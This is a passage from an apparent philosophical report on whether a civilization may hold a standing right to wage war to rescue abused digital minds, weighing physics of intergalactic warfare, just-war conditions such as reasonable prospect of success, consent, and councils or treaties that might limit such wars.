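So far, this report has used an illustrative number for A's chance of beating B. Physics sets some limits on that chance, because A's ships and weapons have to cross the space between them. In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an analysis of war between two civilizations that each fill a galaxy, can use all its energy and have already invented everything useful. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, presented it to a wider audience in 2026. Both assume that nothing travels faster than light. To give the attacker its best chance, they put the galaxies only 2.5 million light-years apart, the distance from ours to Andromeda. They still conclude that war at this scale strongly favors the defender, provided the defender has prepared for it.

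### Beams, projectiles and invasion fleets

A laser is the fastest weapon. If an attacker surrounded its stars with solar collectors and used them to power lasers aimed at a single point, Wiblin says it might deliver 10<sup>35</sup> watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10<sup>32</sup> joules, which the lasers would deliver in about a millisecond. (Wiblin says "a few microseconds", but the slip doesn't affect the argument.) The victims would have no warning, because the first light to reach them would be the beam. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker has to aim at where the target will be five million years after the image it sees.

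*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) applies nuclear deterrence theory to interstellar war. Projectiles can correct their aim on the way, and at high speed they need no explosives. One tonne moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half of Korhonen's figure for the world's nuclear arsenal. However, a projectile fired at Andromeda at 90% of light speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. Even if the defenders didn't spot it until it was inside their own galaxy, they could still have decades or centuries to respond.

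Defenders also don't need to destroy the projectile, since a small push can make it miss. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's physics, estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile sideways at 25 metres per second would take about 10<sup>20</sup> joules. If lasers stationed far out did this 4,000 seconds before impact, the projectile would miss by 100 kilometres, enough to save a small habitat but not a planet. The critique presents this as evidence that deflection takes a lot of energy, but accelerating the projectile to 90% of light speed takes over 10<sup>26</sup> joules, about a million times as much.

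Invasion ships are the least promising weapon because they have to stop when they arrive. A rocket that needs ten tonnes at launch for every tonne it brings up to speed needs a hundred if it must also stop. Magnetic sails could brake the ships without fuel, but they would glow too. Either way, the defenders could watch the fleet slow down for thousands of years. Its crews, millions of years from their own supplies, would then face an enemy with all its industry close by.

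### Punching holes in a fog

These advantages are much smaller for a civilization that stays where it is easy to find. Stars and the planets and solar collectors around them move predictably enough for a beam to hit them after five million years. A prepared defender would therefore take the hydrogen out of its stars and use it to fuel billions of habitats that change course at random.

Suppose one habitat changes its speed by 100 metres per second in a direction that A can't predict. If we ignore gravity, after five million years it could be anywhere within about 1.7 light-years of where A expected it. If A spread its entire 10<sup>35</sup>-watt beam over that area, the light would be about a tenth as bright as sunlight on Earth. Wiblin quotes Millidge comparing such an attack to "trying to punch holes in a fog".

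Scattered computers take longer to exchange information, so B's rulers might scatter only themselves and leave their digital workers on fast, tightly packed machines around a star. A's beams would then kill the victims but miss the rulers responsible.

### Why rescue is harder than conquest

Unlike a conqueror, which may be satisfied with destroying its enemy, A has to capture B's computers undamaged. It must therefore send something that can slow down, arrive intact and hold its position. Wiblin thinks invasion could work only late in a war, after beams and projectiles had badly weakened the defender. So A might have to bombard B for millions of years before it could free anyone, and the bombardment could kill many of the minds it wanted to save.

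A would also be acting on very old news. If B started torturing minds in Andromeda today, A would find out in 2.5 million years, and ships travelling at 90% of light speed would take almost 2.8 million more to get there. Suppose, for illustration, that the abuse has a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year. The chance that it would still be going on when the ships arrived is about 0.5%. If the regime were as durable as Althaus and colleagues fear, it might still be in power by then, but the victims A had heard about could be long dead.

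A rescuer would also risk retaliation. Korhonen considers an attacker that must find the right targets, hit them, destroy the victim's ability to strike back and avoid attack by anyone else. If it is 95% sure of each step, and the steps are independent, it still has an 18.5% chance of suffering a counterattack. At 90% per step, the chance is 34%. A rescuer must also keep the captives alive, and at 95% per step, the chance that all five steps succeed is only 77%. A few survivors might also rebuild. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen says 700), and digital minds could copy themselves much faster.

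Korhonen was writing about unprovoked attacks on potential rivals, which would alarm every civilization that saw them. If A's neighbours had agreed to the right beforehand, they might be less likely to mistake a rescue for the start of a conquest. This is an advantage of a shared right over a lone intervener's decision, although B's friends might not see it that way.

### Planets, stars and galaxies

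The problem looks very different at shorter distances. The distances below are examples.

| | Same solar system | Neighbouring stars | Neighbouring galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 40 light-minutes | 4 light-years | 2.5 million light-years |
| Age of A's news about B | 40 minutes | 4 years | 2.5 million years |
| Age of that news when A's beam lands | 80 minutes | 8 years | 5 million years |
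| B's warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | 4 minutes | 5 months | 280,000 years |

Within one solar system, A could learn of abuse almost as it happened and get inspectors there while the victims were still alive. It might not need to invade. According to an article in Nautilus, a war between planets would be one of attrition, in which each side cuts off supplies, bombs cargo ships and jams radio signals until the other gives up. A could try this against B if B depended on imports, though B's rulers might pass the shortages on to their captives.

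A surprise attack is also easier at this range. The political scientist Daniel Deudney warns in *Dark Skies* (2020) that giant lasers might deliver destructive energy across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. If A and B both had such lasers, each would have a reason to fire first in a crisis. A rescue is most likely to succeed at this range, but the attempt could do enormous damage to both sides.

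Experts disagree about how large an advantage the defender would have in a war between neighbouring stars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that the defender would have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate its forces. Millidge thinks the defender would be only slightly ahead, with attack and defence much more evenly matched than in a war between galaxies.

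I think each is right about a different kind of war.

If a habitat changed its speed by 100 metres per second, it would be at most 25 million kilometres off course after eight years. If A spread the whole output of a star like the Sun over a circle of that radius, the light would be about 140 times as bright as sunlight on Earth, enough to ruin most habitats. So A could probably wreck B from a neighbouring star. But a rescue requires capturing B's computers intact, and for that A would still need ships that brake in full view of B's forces.

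### Errors, probes and unknown physics

The anonymous critic's main complaint is that Millidge's lasers would spread far more than he allows. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the width of the spot is 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the laser array. For infrared light and an array 1,000 kilometres wide, the spot would be almost 30 million kilometres across at Andromeda's distance, whereas Millidge wanted a few hundred. Shrinking it to 200 kilometres would take an array about as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is about a hundred thousand times wider than Millidge's array, far less than the ten billion times the critic alleges.

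The mistake matters less than it seems. If arrays 1,000 kilometres wide delivered a combined 10<sup>35</sup> watts, enough of the light would hit the Earth to blow it apart in about an hour and a half instead of a millisecond. Planets would still be easy targets, and scattered habitats would be no easier to hit. The critic accepts that defence probably has the advantage between galaxies.

A better objection is that Millidge assumes two equally strong sides. Suppose every unit of resources that B puts into defence cancels a thousand units of attack. B is then safe from an equal, but not from a coalition with more than a thousand times its resources. A cruel settlement around a single star could face such a coalition if the rest of its galaxy united against it. Fanatics who held 1% of all resources would be much safer, because a defensive advantage of about a hundred to one would be enough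 to hold off everybody else combined.

An attacker might also infiltrate B with probes that copy themselves. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* rates these as the most practical intergalactic weapon, because they would build their forces from the target's own matter. If a million probes multiplied tenfold every 5,000 years, there would be 10<sup>17</sup> of them after 55,000 years. The probes also appeal to A because, once inside B, they might seize computers without destroying them. Wiblin thinks a prepared defender could find and destroy them, but its surveillance would have to work almost perfectly, even under bombardment.

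Errors might also cause the probes to depart from their mission. At a tenth of light speed they would travel for 25 million years, and radiation could cause about eight trillion bit flips in a one-trillion-bit memory, so they would have to repair themselves constantly. If each copy were 99.9% reliable, only 37% of probes would match the original design after a thousand generations. A rescue probe would also have to recognize suffering in minds that nobody in A had met. If copying errors changed how it did this, A could not correct or recall the army it had sent.

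Unknown physics could upset all of these calculations. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, JordanStone (2026) worries about faster-than-light travel and about vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and transform everything it reached. JordanStone puts the probability that there are dangers able to destroy a galactic civilization at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day", but still leans towards thinking that defence has the advantage. If B could trigger vacuum decay, it might not need defences at all, because A couldn't risk making it desperate.

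### Would strong defences keep the peace?

If an attack uses more resources than the attacker can gain, most civilizations have little reason to launch one. Wiblin therefore expects each galaxy to stay with whoever settled it first.

Others expect much more violence. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concludes that settling the universe could make human annihilation more likely. Danaher (2018), in *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, explains the reasoning in a longer paper by Torres. The philosopher Hobbes thought that people without a government would fight for resources, safety and reputation. Torres argues that no government could keep order among distant colonies, because they would evolve into different species, struggle to communicate and build weapons too powerful for deterrence to be reliable. In one of Torres's scenarios, a colony decides to end all suffering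 by killing everything that can suffer. That colony would share A's concern for mistreated minds, but it wouldn't object to killing them by bombardment.

In a reply to Torres, Ćirković doubts that anyone could build a weapon that destroys galaxies, since pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take the energy released by converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. He also thinks that digital descendants would leave behind the aggression that humans inherited from natural selection. This is less convincing, because competition between artificial agents can also favor spite. His best argument is that plunder wouldn't be worthwhile when there are billions of undefended stars to take instead. Deudney's warning about rapid laser strikes doesn't contradict this, since Deudney accepts that distance rules them out beyond the inner solar system.

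But the argument about plunder doesn't apply to rescue. Settlers could take an empty star instead of B's, but A has to go to B because the victims are there. Danaher doubts Torres's forecast for a similar reason, asking, "Why should I care about what my neighbours 200 light years away are doing?" A standing right gives A a reason to care. Wiblin's forecast of peace excludes attackers with ideological motives, and a civilization committed to rescue could be one of them. He adds that an attacker who wants the other side to stop doing something could probably achieve more by negotiation or trade. If B has strong defences, A should be more likely to choose those options, unless it has already bound itself to attack.

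### Attacking before they scatter

The same defences would protect a host that tortures minds. A might be able to free those minds while B is still a young settlement around one star, but may never be able to once B has scattered its computers across a galaxy. In the bargaining model, A may attack when it expects its chance of winning to fall sharply, and B's dispersal could cause a permanent fall. Wiblin expects the settlement of space to decide who holds what within a few million years, so A could see that period as its only opportunity.

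Some American planners reasoned this way early in the Cold War. Korhonen describes a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that briefed President Eisenhower in 1954 on deliberately provoking war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious menace. They thought that a war that was bound to come eventually would be less destructive if it came soon. The United States didn't provoke one, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without the war they had thought inevitable.

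A would have to make an even harder prediction, because it would have to attack before most of the abuse had happened. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 young settlements will go on to torture minds, and that A's forecasts are right 90% of the time for both kinds of settlement. A would correctly identify nine of the ten future torturers, but it would also accuse 99 of the 990 harmless settlements. If it attacked all 108 settlements it accused, eleven out of every twelve it attacked would be harmless.

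Settlements that knew about this policy would try to scatter before A could reach them. They might leave in secret, refuse inspectors and arm their ships. Harmless settlements would have as much reason to do this as those that would later commit torture.

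## Can a standing right pass the just-war test of reasonable prospects of success?

If strong defences and long distances make a rescue likely to fail, it may be wrong to attempt one. Just-war theory, which addresses when people may go to war and how they may fight, requires a war to have reasonable prospects of success, meaning an adequate chance of achieving its just aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists this condition alongside just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, last resort and proportionality. Proportionality means that the war's harm must not be excessive relative to the good it achieves.

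The condition was a late addition to just-war theory. Neilsen (2023) notes in *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?* that it was not part of the Christian idea of a just war that Augustine and Thomas Aquinas developed. Political Theology's *The Ethics of a Just Protracted War* traces it to the Spanish Renaissance thinkers Francisco de Vitoria and Francisco Suárez. It was meant to keep a war that began justly from becoming long, vengeful and futile. International law doesn't contain the condition, as Lang (2024) points out in *Against the Odds*, but the commission that developed the responsibility to protect included it in its 2001 report.

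War is certain to kill people but may not achieve the good it is meant to do. Lang adds that soldiers fight under orders, so leaders who order a hopeless attack are wasting other people's lives. There is no agreed number for "reasonable", and Lang takes it to mean "not very low". Harbour (2011), in *Reasonable probability of success as a moral criterion*, tries to make the condition less vague by speaking of "probability" instead of "hope" or "chance" and asking for better evidence.

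### What would count as success?

An army can win a war of rescue without rescuing anyone, for example if A destroys B's fleet while B deletes its captives. The 2001 report, which Helal quotes, says that military intervention "is not justified if actual protection cannot be achieved".

The chance of success is therefore lower than the chance of victory. Suppose A has a 50% chance of defeating B, the captives have a 60% chance of surviving if it does, and A then has a 70% chance of keeping the survivors safe. The rescue then has a 21% chance of success. Keeping the survivors safe could be the hardest step, because freed minds need computers and energy for as long as they live, and those their owner edited may need repair.

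Helal thinks the commission's definition is still too narrow because it leaves out what happens afterwards. Many people praised the intervention in Libya as a model before the country collapsed into fighting between militias and Mali faced an insurgency armed with weapons from Libya. Helal would call a humanitarian war unsuccessful if it saved lives but caused greater insecurity across a region or the world. This standard is demanding, since hardly anyone planning to protect Benghazi could have forecast events in Mali, but a rescue achieves little if it only moves the killing somewhere else.

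Harbour would widen the definition in a different way, by including morally defensible aims that an army can achieve without military victory. A might be unable to defeat B but still able to rescue a third of the captives or make B stop its worst tortures. A limited war for such an aim could have reasonable prospects even if a conquest would have none. But A would have to name its aim before attacking, because the condition would never rule out a war if A could call whatever it achieved a success.

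### Does proportionality already cover it?

A war that will probably fail can usually be expected to do more harm than good, so proportionality would rule it out anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the success condition "a surmountable hurdle on the way to proportionality". According to the entry, if fighting is still the least awful option despite the poor odds, the odds don't matter any further.

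Between human states, it rarely matters whether the success condition is separate from proportionality, but with digital minds it could matter enormously, because there may be so many of them. Suppose B holds a trillion captives, and a war has a 1% chance of freeing them all but would kill a billion innocent people. On average, the war would free ten minds for every person it killed, so by a simple count it is proportionate. A may therefore fight it if proportionality is the only test, but not if A must also pass a separate test of success, because the war would fail 99 times out of 100.

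A separate test seems wise, mainly because nobody can estimate such small chances well. If the true chance were one in 2,000 instead of one in 100, the war would free half a billion minds on average and kill twice that many people. An intervener could easily misjudge its chances by that much against a society it has never fought.

Other arguments for keeping the condition separate concern who makes the decision. Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, defends the common view that people may defend themselves even when they will probably fail, but that states need a reasonable prospect of success before they go to war. She argues that this difference comes from the nature of political authority and responsibility, which have no counterpart when one person fights off an attacker. Harbour likewise thinks the condition's special contribution is that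 leaders must accept moral responsibility for the harm a failure would cause.

In 2023 Uniacke defended another condition, necessity, against the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, who wanted to merge it with proportionality. In her example, children are overheating in a locked car, and a passer-by can try to break the window with a screwdriver or with somebody else's valuable antique war club. Judging whether the screwdriver would break the glass is mostly prediction, while judging whether the children matter more than the club depends on values. The same distinction is a reason to consider success separately. If A is horrified by what B does, it will easily decide that the captives matter more than its ships, but its horror is no evidence that the ships can save them.

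A war can also be unnecessary even if it has good prospects of success. In the earlier bargaining example, the best settlement for A would protect more minds than war would on average.

### Hopeless resistance

People sometimes admire those who fight without any hope of winning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) retells an example from the philosopher Daniel Statman in which killers have surrounded Wayne's shelter. Wayne can shoot one or two of them but can't save himself. If force is justified only when it might work, he must let them kill him without a fight. Statman thinks this result refutes any theory that implies it.

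Philosophers who want to let Wayne fight usually look for something else he could achieve. Statman suggests that he can still defend his honour, and others describe his resistance as a protest against the wrong. But Uniacke, quoted in Husak's *The Vindication of Good Over Evil* (2018), argues that someone who doesn't believe force can fend off a threat "to some extent" can't justify that force as self-defence.

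In August 1914, Germany demanded passage through Belgium for its army. Belgium fought, even though its chief of staff had told the government that the army had no chance of halting the Germans alone. According to McInerney, in *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, Belgium delayed the Germans by only two days and suffered about 5,000 civilian casualties that month, yet most commentators think it was right to resist. McInerney explains this by counting deterrence as a kind of success, since even a defeated country can damage the invader's army and make other aggressors expect a fight.

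Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived the debate, because many experts expected Kyiv to fall within a week. If Ukraine's leaders had trusted those forecasts and applied the condition strictly, they would have surrendered. Neilsen suggests that success could include weakening the invader, keeping most of the country's independence or reaching a stalemate, and also considers dropping the condition altogether. Public Discourse (2023) argues that Ukraine had already succeeded by surviving. *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?* takes the middle position that the condition holds unless the weaker side is fighting for its survival. Its 2024 abstract applies this view to Ukraine and to ancient Melos, a small island that defied Athens.

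Another objection is that nobody can forecast wars well enough to use the condition. *Likelihood of Success, the Science of War, and the False Security* (2024) suggests abandoning it for this reason, among others. Eckert's *Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success* gives an example of how quickly the odds can change. By early 1995, rebels in Sierra Leone had come within twenty kilometres of the capital. The government then hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company, and within about eighteen months the rebels signed a peace agreement. After the company left, the rebels resumed their attacks.

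But poor forecasts don't help A's case much. The leaders of a country under attack have to act, and surrender may be as dangerous as fighting. A, however, is choosing whether to start a war, and if it can't tell whether the war would free the captives or kill them, it has a reason to hold back.

The other arguments that Ukraine and Belgium were right to fight also apply poorly to a rescue. A isn't fighting for its own survival. Its fleet might show that somebody thought the captives worth dying for, and some captives might be glad if they ever heard of it. Deterrence is the most plausible argument, since a failed attack on B might still frighten other hosts. But A would then be risking the lives of B's captives to protect minds elsewhere, which is much harder to justify than a nation risking its own people for its own future.

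### May A gamble with the captives' lives?

Eckert calls a state that fights a hopeless war "suicidal and imprudent" if it invites destruction on itself, and "homicidal and unjust" if it imposes destruction on others. B's captives live in the country that A would attack, so a failed rescue could be homicidal towards the people it was meant to save.

In Ukraine, many civilians volunteered to fight, and Neilsen asks whether a population that wants to resist hopeless odds shouldn't have the right to decide that for itself. Several philosophers argue that a rescuer, too, needs the victims' consent, or at least must not act against a valid refusal. Bowen's *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* compares this condition with a weaker one, under which rescuers need consent only if they put the victims at risk. A war over computers would put nearly all of B's captives at risk, so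 the requirement on A would be the same under either condition.

Some philosophers accept neither version. *Revolution and Intervention* reports that several prominent philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, think an intervention that meets the usual just-war conditions is permissible whether or not its beneficiaries welcome it. Requiring unanimous consent would be absurd, because one captive could then block the rescue of a billion others. The philosopher Jonathan Parry avoids this by letting rescuers act for those who don't refuse, without counting any benefit to those who do. If half of B's captives validly refused, A could weigh only the benefit to the other half against the deaths of the innocent people the war would kill.

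A can't poll captives it can't reach, and a captive whose owner has edited it to love captivity can't validly refuse rescue. So A has to guess what the captives would choose if they could think freely. Their choice may depend on how badly B treats them. Suppose a free life is worth 100, a life of dull forced labour 50, death 0 and a life of torture −50. Suppose also that a war would free 20% of the captives, kill 30% and leave the other 50% as they were.

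For a tortured mind, the war is worth 20 − 25 = −5 on average, far better than the −50 of its current life. For a mind doing forced labour, the war is worth 20 + 25 = 45, slightly worse than the 50 it already has. So whether the war is a good gamble depends on how bad the mind's life already is, as well as on the odds. The war would be a bad gamble even for the tortured mind if B took revenge on those left behind and made their lives worth −150.

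So A may sometimes risk lives that aren't its own, but only if the captives would probably accept the risk, which mostly limits A to intervening against the worst abuses. A should be especially careful if it can fight with machines that feel nothing, because none of its own people would die in a failed attack and it would lose one of the ordinary reasons for caution.

### Judging a war and judging a rule

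Most of this debate concerns a government deciding about one war, but a declared right is a rule that may lead to many wars or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war describes two approaches that fit this difference. Some philosophers first work out which laws and institutions for war would be best, while others begin with the moral reasons for and against each act.

A standing right can fail the test even if every war fought under it would pass. Suppose that A's declaration leads to ten rescues, each of which saves a million more lives than are lost in it. The declaration also leads hosts that A never attacks to hide their captives, use them for blackmail or delete them early, and 20 million minds die who would otherwise have lived. The right has then done twice as much harm as good, even though all ten wars look good. A would probably never count those 20 million deaths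 when it reviewed its wars, because they happened far from any battlefield.

Governments also apply rules badly. The same entry says that attacking an enemy who hasn't yet attacked could in principle be a last resort, but that the law should stay strict because in practice people nearly always overestimate what force can do. It also says that humanitarian intervention rarely succeeds and often makes things worse. The three rescues of the 1970s count against such a general judgment, but the Libyan case supports it.

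A rule can also pass because it includes wars that would fail, if fighting them keeps other hosts deterred. Suppose that 100 hosts want to torture minds and that A's declaration deters 90 of them, which does one unit of good per host by protecting the victims. The other ten are so strong that attacking any of them would do three units more harm than good. If A attacks all ten, the rule still does more good than harm, by 90 − 30 = 60. If A spares them, the total is 90 this time, but other hosts learn that A doesn't attack the strong, and some of the 90 may no longer be deterred.

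Someone who judges only by rules might tell A to fight the ten wars. A would then be attacking people it will not help, to keep a threat believable elsewhere. This would be easier to defend if A knew that fewer hosts would torture minds as a result. But the deterrent effect is usually a guess, while the harm to the people in the war is fairly certain. If the right only permits force, A can at least apply the success condition again before each war, a choice it would lose under a duty to intervene or with machines built to attack automatically.

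### Strong abusers and weak ones

The success condition seems to protect those who least deserve it. If A must not fight when it would probably lose, a cruel host with powerful defences is safe from attack, while a less cruel host with weak defences isn't. Lang considers the same complaint about self-defence, that resisting a bully becomes less acceptable the bigger he is. He answers that war, unlike a boxing match, kills soldiers and civilians, and their deaths are no less real when the enemy is strong.

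The answer also applies to rescue. If A spares B, it isn't approving of what B does, and it can still oppose the abuse without fighting. In his doctoral thesis, McInerney similarly denies that the success condition gives the United States a form of moral immunity because of its power.

But hosts can respond to a rule they know in advance. If A announces that it will attack only when it has at least a 30% chance of success, B needs enough weapons to keep A's chance at 29%. Suppose that abuse is worth 10 to B and those weapons would cost it 4. B then gains 6 by arming itself and continuing the abuse. Neilsen makes the related point that the condition's emphasis on military advantage could encourage states to build more powerful weapons. A vague threshold might help a little, since B wouldn't know how many weapons were enough, but it could also lead B to build far more than it needed.

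Weak hosts face a different problem, because A might attack them on weak evidence. Suppose A thinks it is 20% likely that a weak host is torturing ten million minds, and that freeing them would kill one million innocent people. On average the attack would save two million and kill one million, so it may look proportionate even though the host is probably innocent. Against a strong host, where a war would kill a billion, an attack would be disproportionate even if A were certain of the torture. Most of A's mistaken attacks would therefore be on weak hosts. The success condition would not prevent these attacks, because A would easily win, so a separate condition should require strong proof before A attacks a weak host.

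### How many civilizations?

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can show when a standing right might do more good than harm. Suppose that each civilization has a 20% chance of committing grave abuse over some long period, and that the right lowers this to 10%. Suppose also that the right raises the chance of war between each pair of civilizations by two percentage points over the same period.

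With two civilizations, the right prevents 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 abuses and causes 0.02 wars on average, so it does more good than harm if a war is less than ten times as bad as an abuse. With ten civilizations, it prevents one abuse on average, but there are 45 pairs, so it causes 45 × 0.02 = 0.9 wars. It then does more good than harm only if a war is less than about 1.1 times as bad as an abuse. With *n* civilizations, this limit is 10/(*n* − 1). It falls as *n* grows because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of civilizations.

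The calculation treats all abuses as equally bad and all wars as equally bad. It also assumes that every civilization holds the right against every other, that adding more civilizations doesn't strengthen deterrence, and that wars don't spread. The table gives the limit when only one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Limit with two civilizations | Limit with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 | 1.1 |
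| The right ends abuse completely | 20 | 2.2 |
| The right cuts abuse from 20% only to 18% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Blackmail cancels half the reduction in abuse | 5 | 0.6 |
| Each pair gains half a point of war risk | 40 | 4.4 |
| Harm from war counts five times as much as harm from abuse | 2 | 0.2 |

Many people would accept something like the last row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence explains that, on a standard view, killing an innocent person as the lesser evil requires a benefit much larger than the harm. A supporter of the right who shares that view has to show that the right would prevent far more harm than its wars would do to innocent people.

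Even if the right deterred all abuse, the limit would only double (second row), whereas cutting the added risk of war to a quarter would quadruple it. Each new member also worsens the trade-off for the whole group. Adding an eleventh civilization prevents another 0.1 abuses but adds ten new pairs and 0.2 wars, so including it does more good than harm only if a war is less than half as bad as an abuse.

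Distance could change this. If each civilization can fight only its four nearest neighbours, a group of *n* has 2*n* pairs that might go to war, and the limit stays at 2.5 however large the group becomes. Wars that spread would lower the limit. With 45 independent pairs, there is a 60% chance of at least one extra war. If any such war drew in all ten civilizations and did five times as much harm as a war between two, the limit would be about a third.

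Some people will object to this comparison because abuse could be far worse than war. A host might torture a trillion minds for thousands of years, while a war might kill ten billion people and then end. If a war is only a hundredth as bad as an abuse, the right does more good than harm with as many as a thousand civilizations, even though it would then cause almost 10,000 wars. But a war that destroyed two flourishing civilizations, along with everyone who would have lived in them, could be worse than most abuses. For ordinary abuses and ordinary wars, the limit is already close to one with ten civilizations, so the case for giving everyone the right depends heavily on keeping the number of possible fights small.

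### Harms that others choose to inflict

These sums include harm that A would not do itself. B may kill its captives because A declared the right, or another ruler may copy A's language to justify a conquest. It seems unfair to count all of this harm against A, since B and the other ruler would be making their own choices.

*International Rescue and Mediated Consequences* (2012) defends a version of this thought. In one example, rebels face mass murder and could overthrow their government quickly, but their success would lead a frightened dictator next door to kill even more of his own people. Most people would think the rebels may still fight. The article's argument is that if the rebels may ignore harms that another person chooses to cause, so may a foreign army that does the same thing, for the same victims and with the same results.

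One possible reason to hold interveners to a stricter standard than rebels is that states are better at foreseeing such harms. But well-informed rebels could foresee them too, and it still seems wrong to tell those rebels to submit. Another is that rebels owe more to their own people than to strangers, while an intervener owes the same to everyone. This works in some cases, but if A had sold B the computers on which B tortures minds, A might owe those minds special help. A third is that only the rebels are risking their own lives. But someone who may defend himself may usually hire a bodyguard to do it for him, and the article finds no general reason why a foreign state couldn't act as the bodyguard. It concludes that nobody has yet fully justified the stricter standard.

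That conclusion is of limited help to A, because the article deliberately sets aside harm to the people the intervention is meant to help. B can most easily take revenge by killing its own captives. Those deaths count fully against the war's success, whoever is to blame, because the war's purpose is to protect the captives.

Responsibility for harm to everyone else depends partly on how predictable the harm was. The article compares two English court cases. In one, a decorator left a house unlocked, a burglar robbed it, and the court held the decorator liable. In the other, a council broke a water main, making a house unsafe. The tenant moved out, and squatters then wrecked the house. The court did not hold the council liable for the squatters' damage, because nobody in that neighbourhood had expected squatters. The article doubts that interventions are abused much more often than rebellions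 are. But A is declaring a permanent rule, and after Russia's demands of 1853 and Hitler's of 1938, it should foresee that somebody could use the rule as a pretext.

If every such harm counts fully, B can make any rescue wrong by threatening something worse. Lang's essay offers part of an answer. Suppose a mugger threatens to kill his victim unless the victim hands over £50. The victim may not kill to save £50, but he may push the mugger away, and if the mugger then tries to kill him, he may kill in self-defence. Lang argues that the mugger can't remove the victim's right to resist just by threatening to escalate. In the same way, B's leaders can't take away A's right to intervene just by threatening to fight back, and harm to them counts for less because they are responsible for the abuse. But Lang's victim is defending his own life, whereas B's captives are the ones who will die if A ignores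 a threat against them.

A rule that fails badly would still fail if A discounted the harms that others choose. Suppose half the harm in the ten-civilization example comes from such choices and falls on people other than the captives. If A counts that half at 50%, the limit rises from 1.1 to about 1.5, and if A ignores it, the limit rises to 2.2. A also has a weaker claim to a discount than the rebels, who must decide under immediate threat from soldiers, because A can spend centuries studying how hosts are likely to react before it declares anything.

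## Could the right be designed to protect minds without provoking war?

In the ten-civilization example, the right caused so many wars because every civilization could use it alone against every other. Under other designs, a council could decide when to use force, hosts could accept the rules in advance, or rescuers could refuse to help rebels. Each would probably prevent some wars, but would also leave some minds unprotected. A more unusual proposal lets A and B make the same demands as before and changes only what happens when they can't agree.

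### Asking a council first

In *Authorising humanitarian intervention*, Recchia (2016) argues that nobody should fight a humanitarian war without approval from the UN Security Council or a suitable regional body, such as NATO or the African Union. He concedes that these bodies fall short of democratic standards, but argues that requiring their approval has five benefits. Rival powers are less likely to mistake an approved rescue for a conquest and respond with a larger war. Aggressors find it harder to use victims as a pretext, because other governments can send investigators and ask to see the intelligence. Honest interveners make fewer mistakes, since a single government under pressure tends to form a view early and fit later evidence to it. Rebels can't count on rescue if they have to persuade many governments instead of one. And countries that voted for a war are more willing to help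 rebuild afterwards.

Recchia's best evidence for the third and fifth results comes from Bosnia. From 1993 Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, used fragmentary evidence to urge air strikes on the Bosnian Serbs. President Clinton waited for NATO's consent, which Recchia thinks raised the standard of proof and led the allies to commit peacekeepers. By contrast, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 without UN approval and at first recruited about 16,000 troops from other countries, but only about 7,000 remained by May 2007. However, thousands of people died in Bosnia while NATO hesitated.

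A council does least to prevent mistakes when its members already agree. In 2011 the Security Council quickly approved force to protect Libyan civilians, partly because Qaddafi had few allies. The intervening states then overthrew him, which Russia thought went well beyond what the Council had approved.

The usual objection to requiring a council's approval is that it abandons victims. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a rescue, NATO needs a consensus, and approval may come after most of the killing is over. Recchia replies that people blame vetoes for inaction caused by a lack of will. No government asked for a mandate to stop the killing in Rwanda, and he agrees with the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that the Council would readily have granted one. Nobody seriously tried to buy Russia's consent over Syria, although Washington had offered Moscow hundreds of millions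 of dollars for its cooperation before the 1991 Gulf War. Recchia is also unimpressed by the unapproved rescues of the 1970s. After Tanzania removed Amin, a civil war killed an estimated 500,000 Ugandans, more than the 300,000 who had died under Amin.

This reply works better for Rwanda than for Syria, because governments that expect a veto have little reason to prepare a rescue. Kuperman adds that vetoes would shield the permanent members' allies, who would then have less to fear from committing atrocities.

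Civilizations could set up a council without vetoes. Suppose five members vote, and each judges an accusation correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must agree, they approve 33% of justified rescues and about 0.03% of mistaken ones. If four votes are enough, they approve 74% of justified rescues and only 0.7% of mistaken ones. They would approve more mistaken rescues if members shared the same mistakes, as Libya suggests they often do. Without a veto, a strong member could also lose a vote and then fight on the host's side. Any council would be slow if its members lived 50 light-years apart, because each question and answer would take a century.

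### Consent before anyone settles

A would have less need for a council's approval if B had already agreed to the rule. The treaty that divides up space could include a short list of forbidden acts and a right to inspect, and give each civilization its share only if it accepted both. B would then know, before it built anything, what could lead others to use force against it. A and B would also read the same definitions before either committed itself, which removes one cause of a commitment race. If A attacked after a proven breach, B's allies would have less reason to see the attack as a conquest.

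The list should contain things that inspectors can check. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that outsiders can verify afterwards by observing what the parties did, and suggest that this kind of verification is close to necessary for enforcement by a court or any other outsider. Inspectors can check whether B registered its large computers and opened them on request, but would find it much harder to check whether B kept a promise to cause no suffering.

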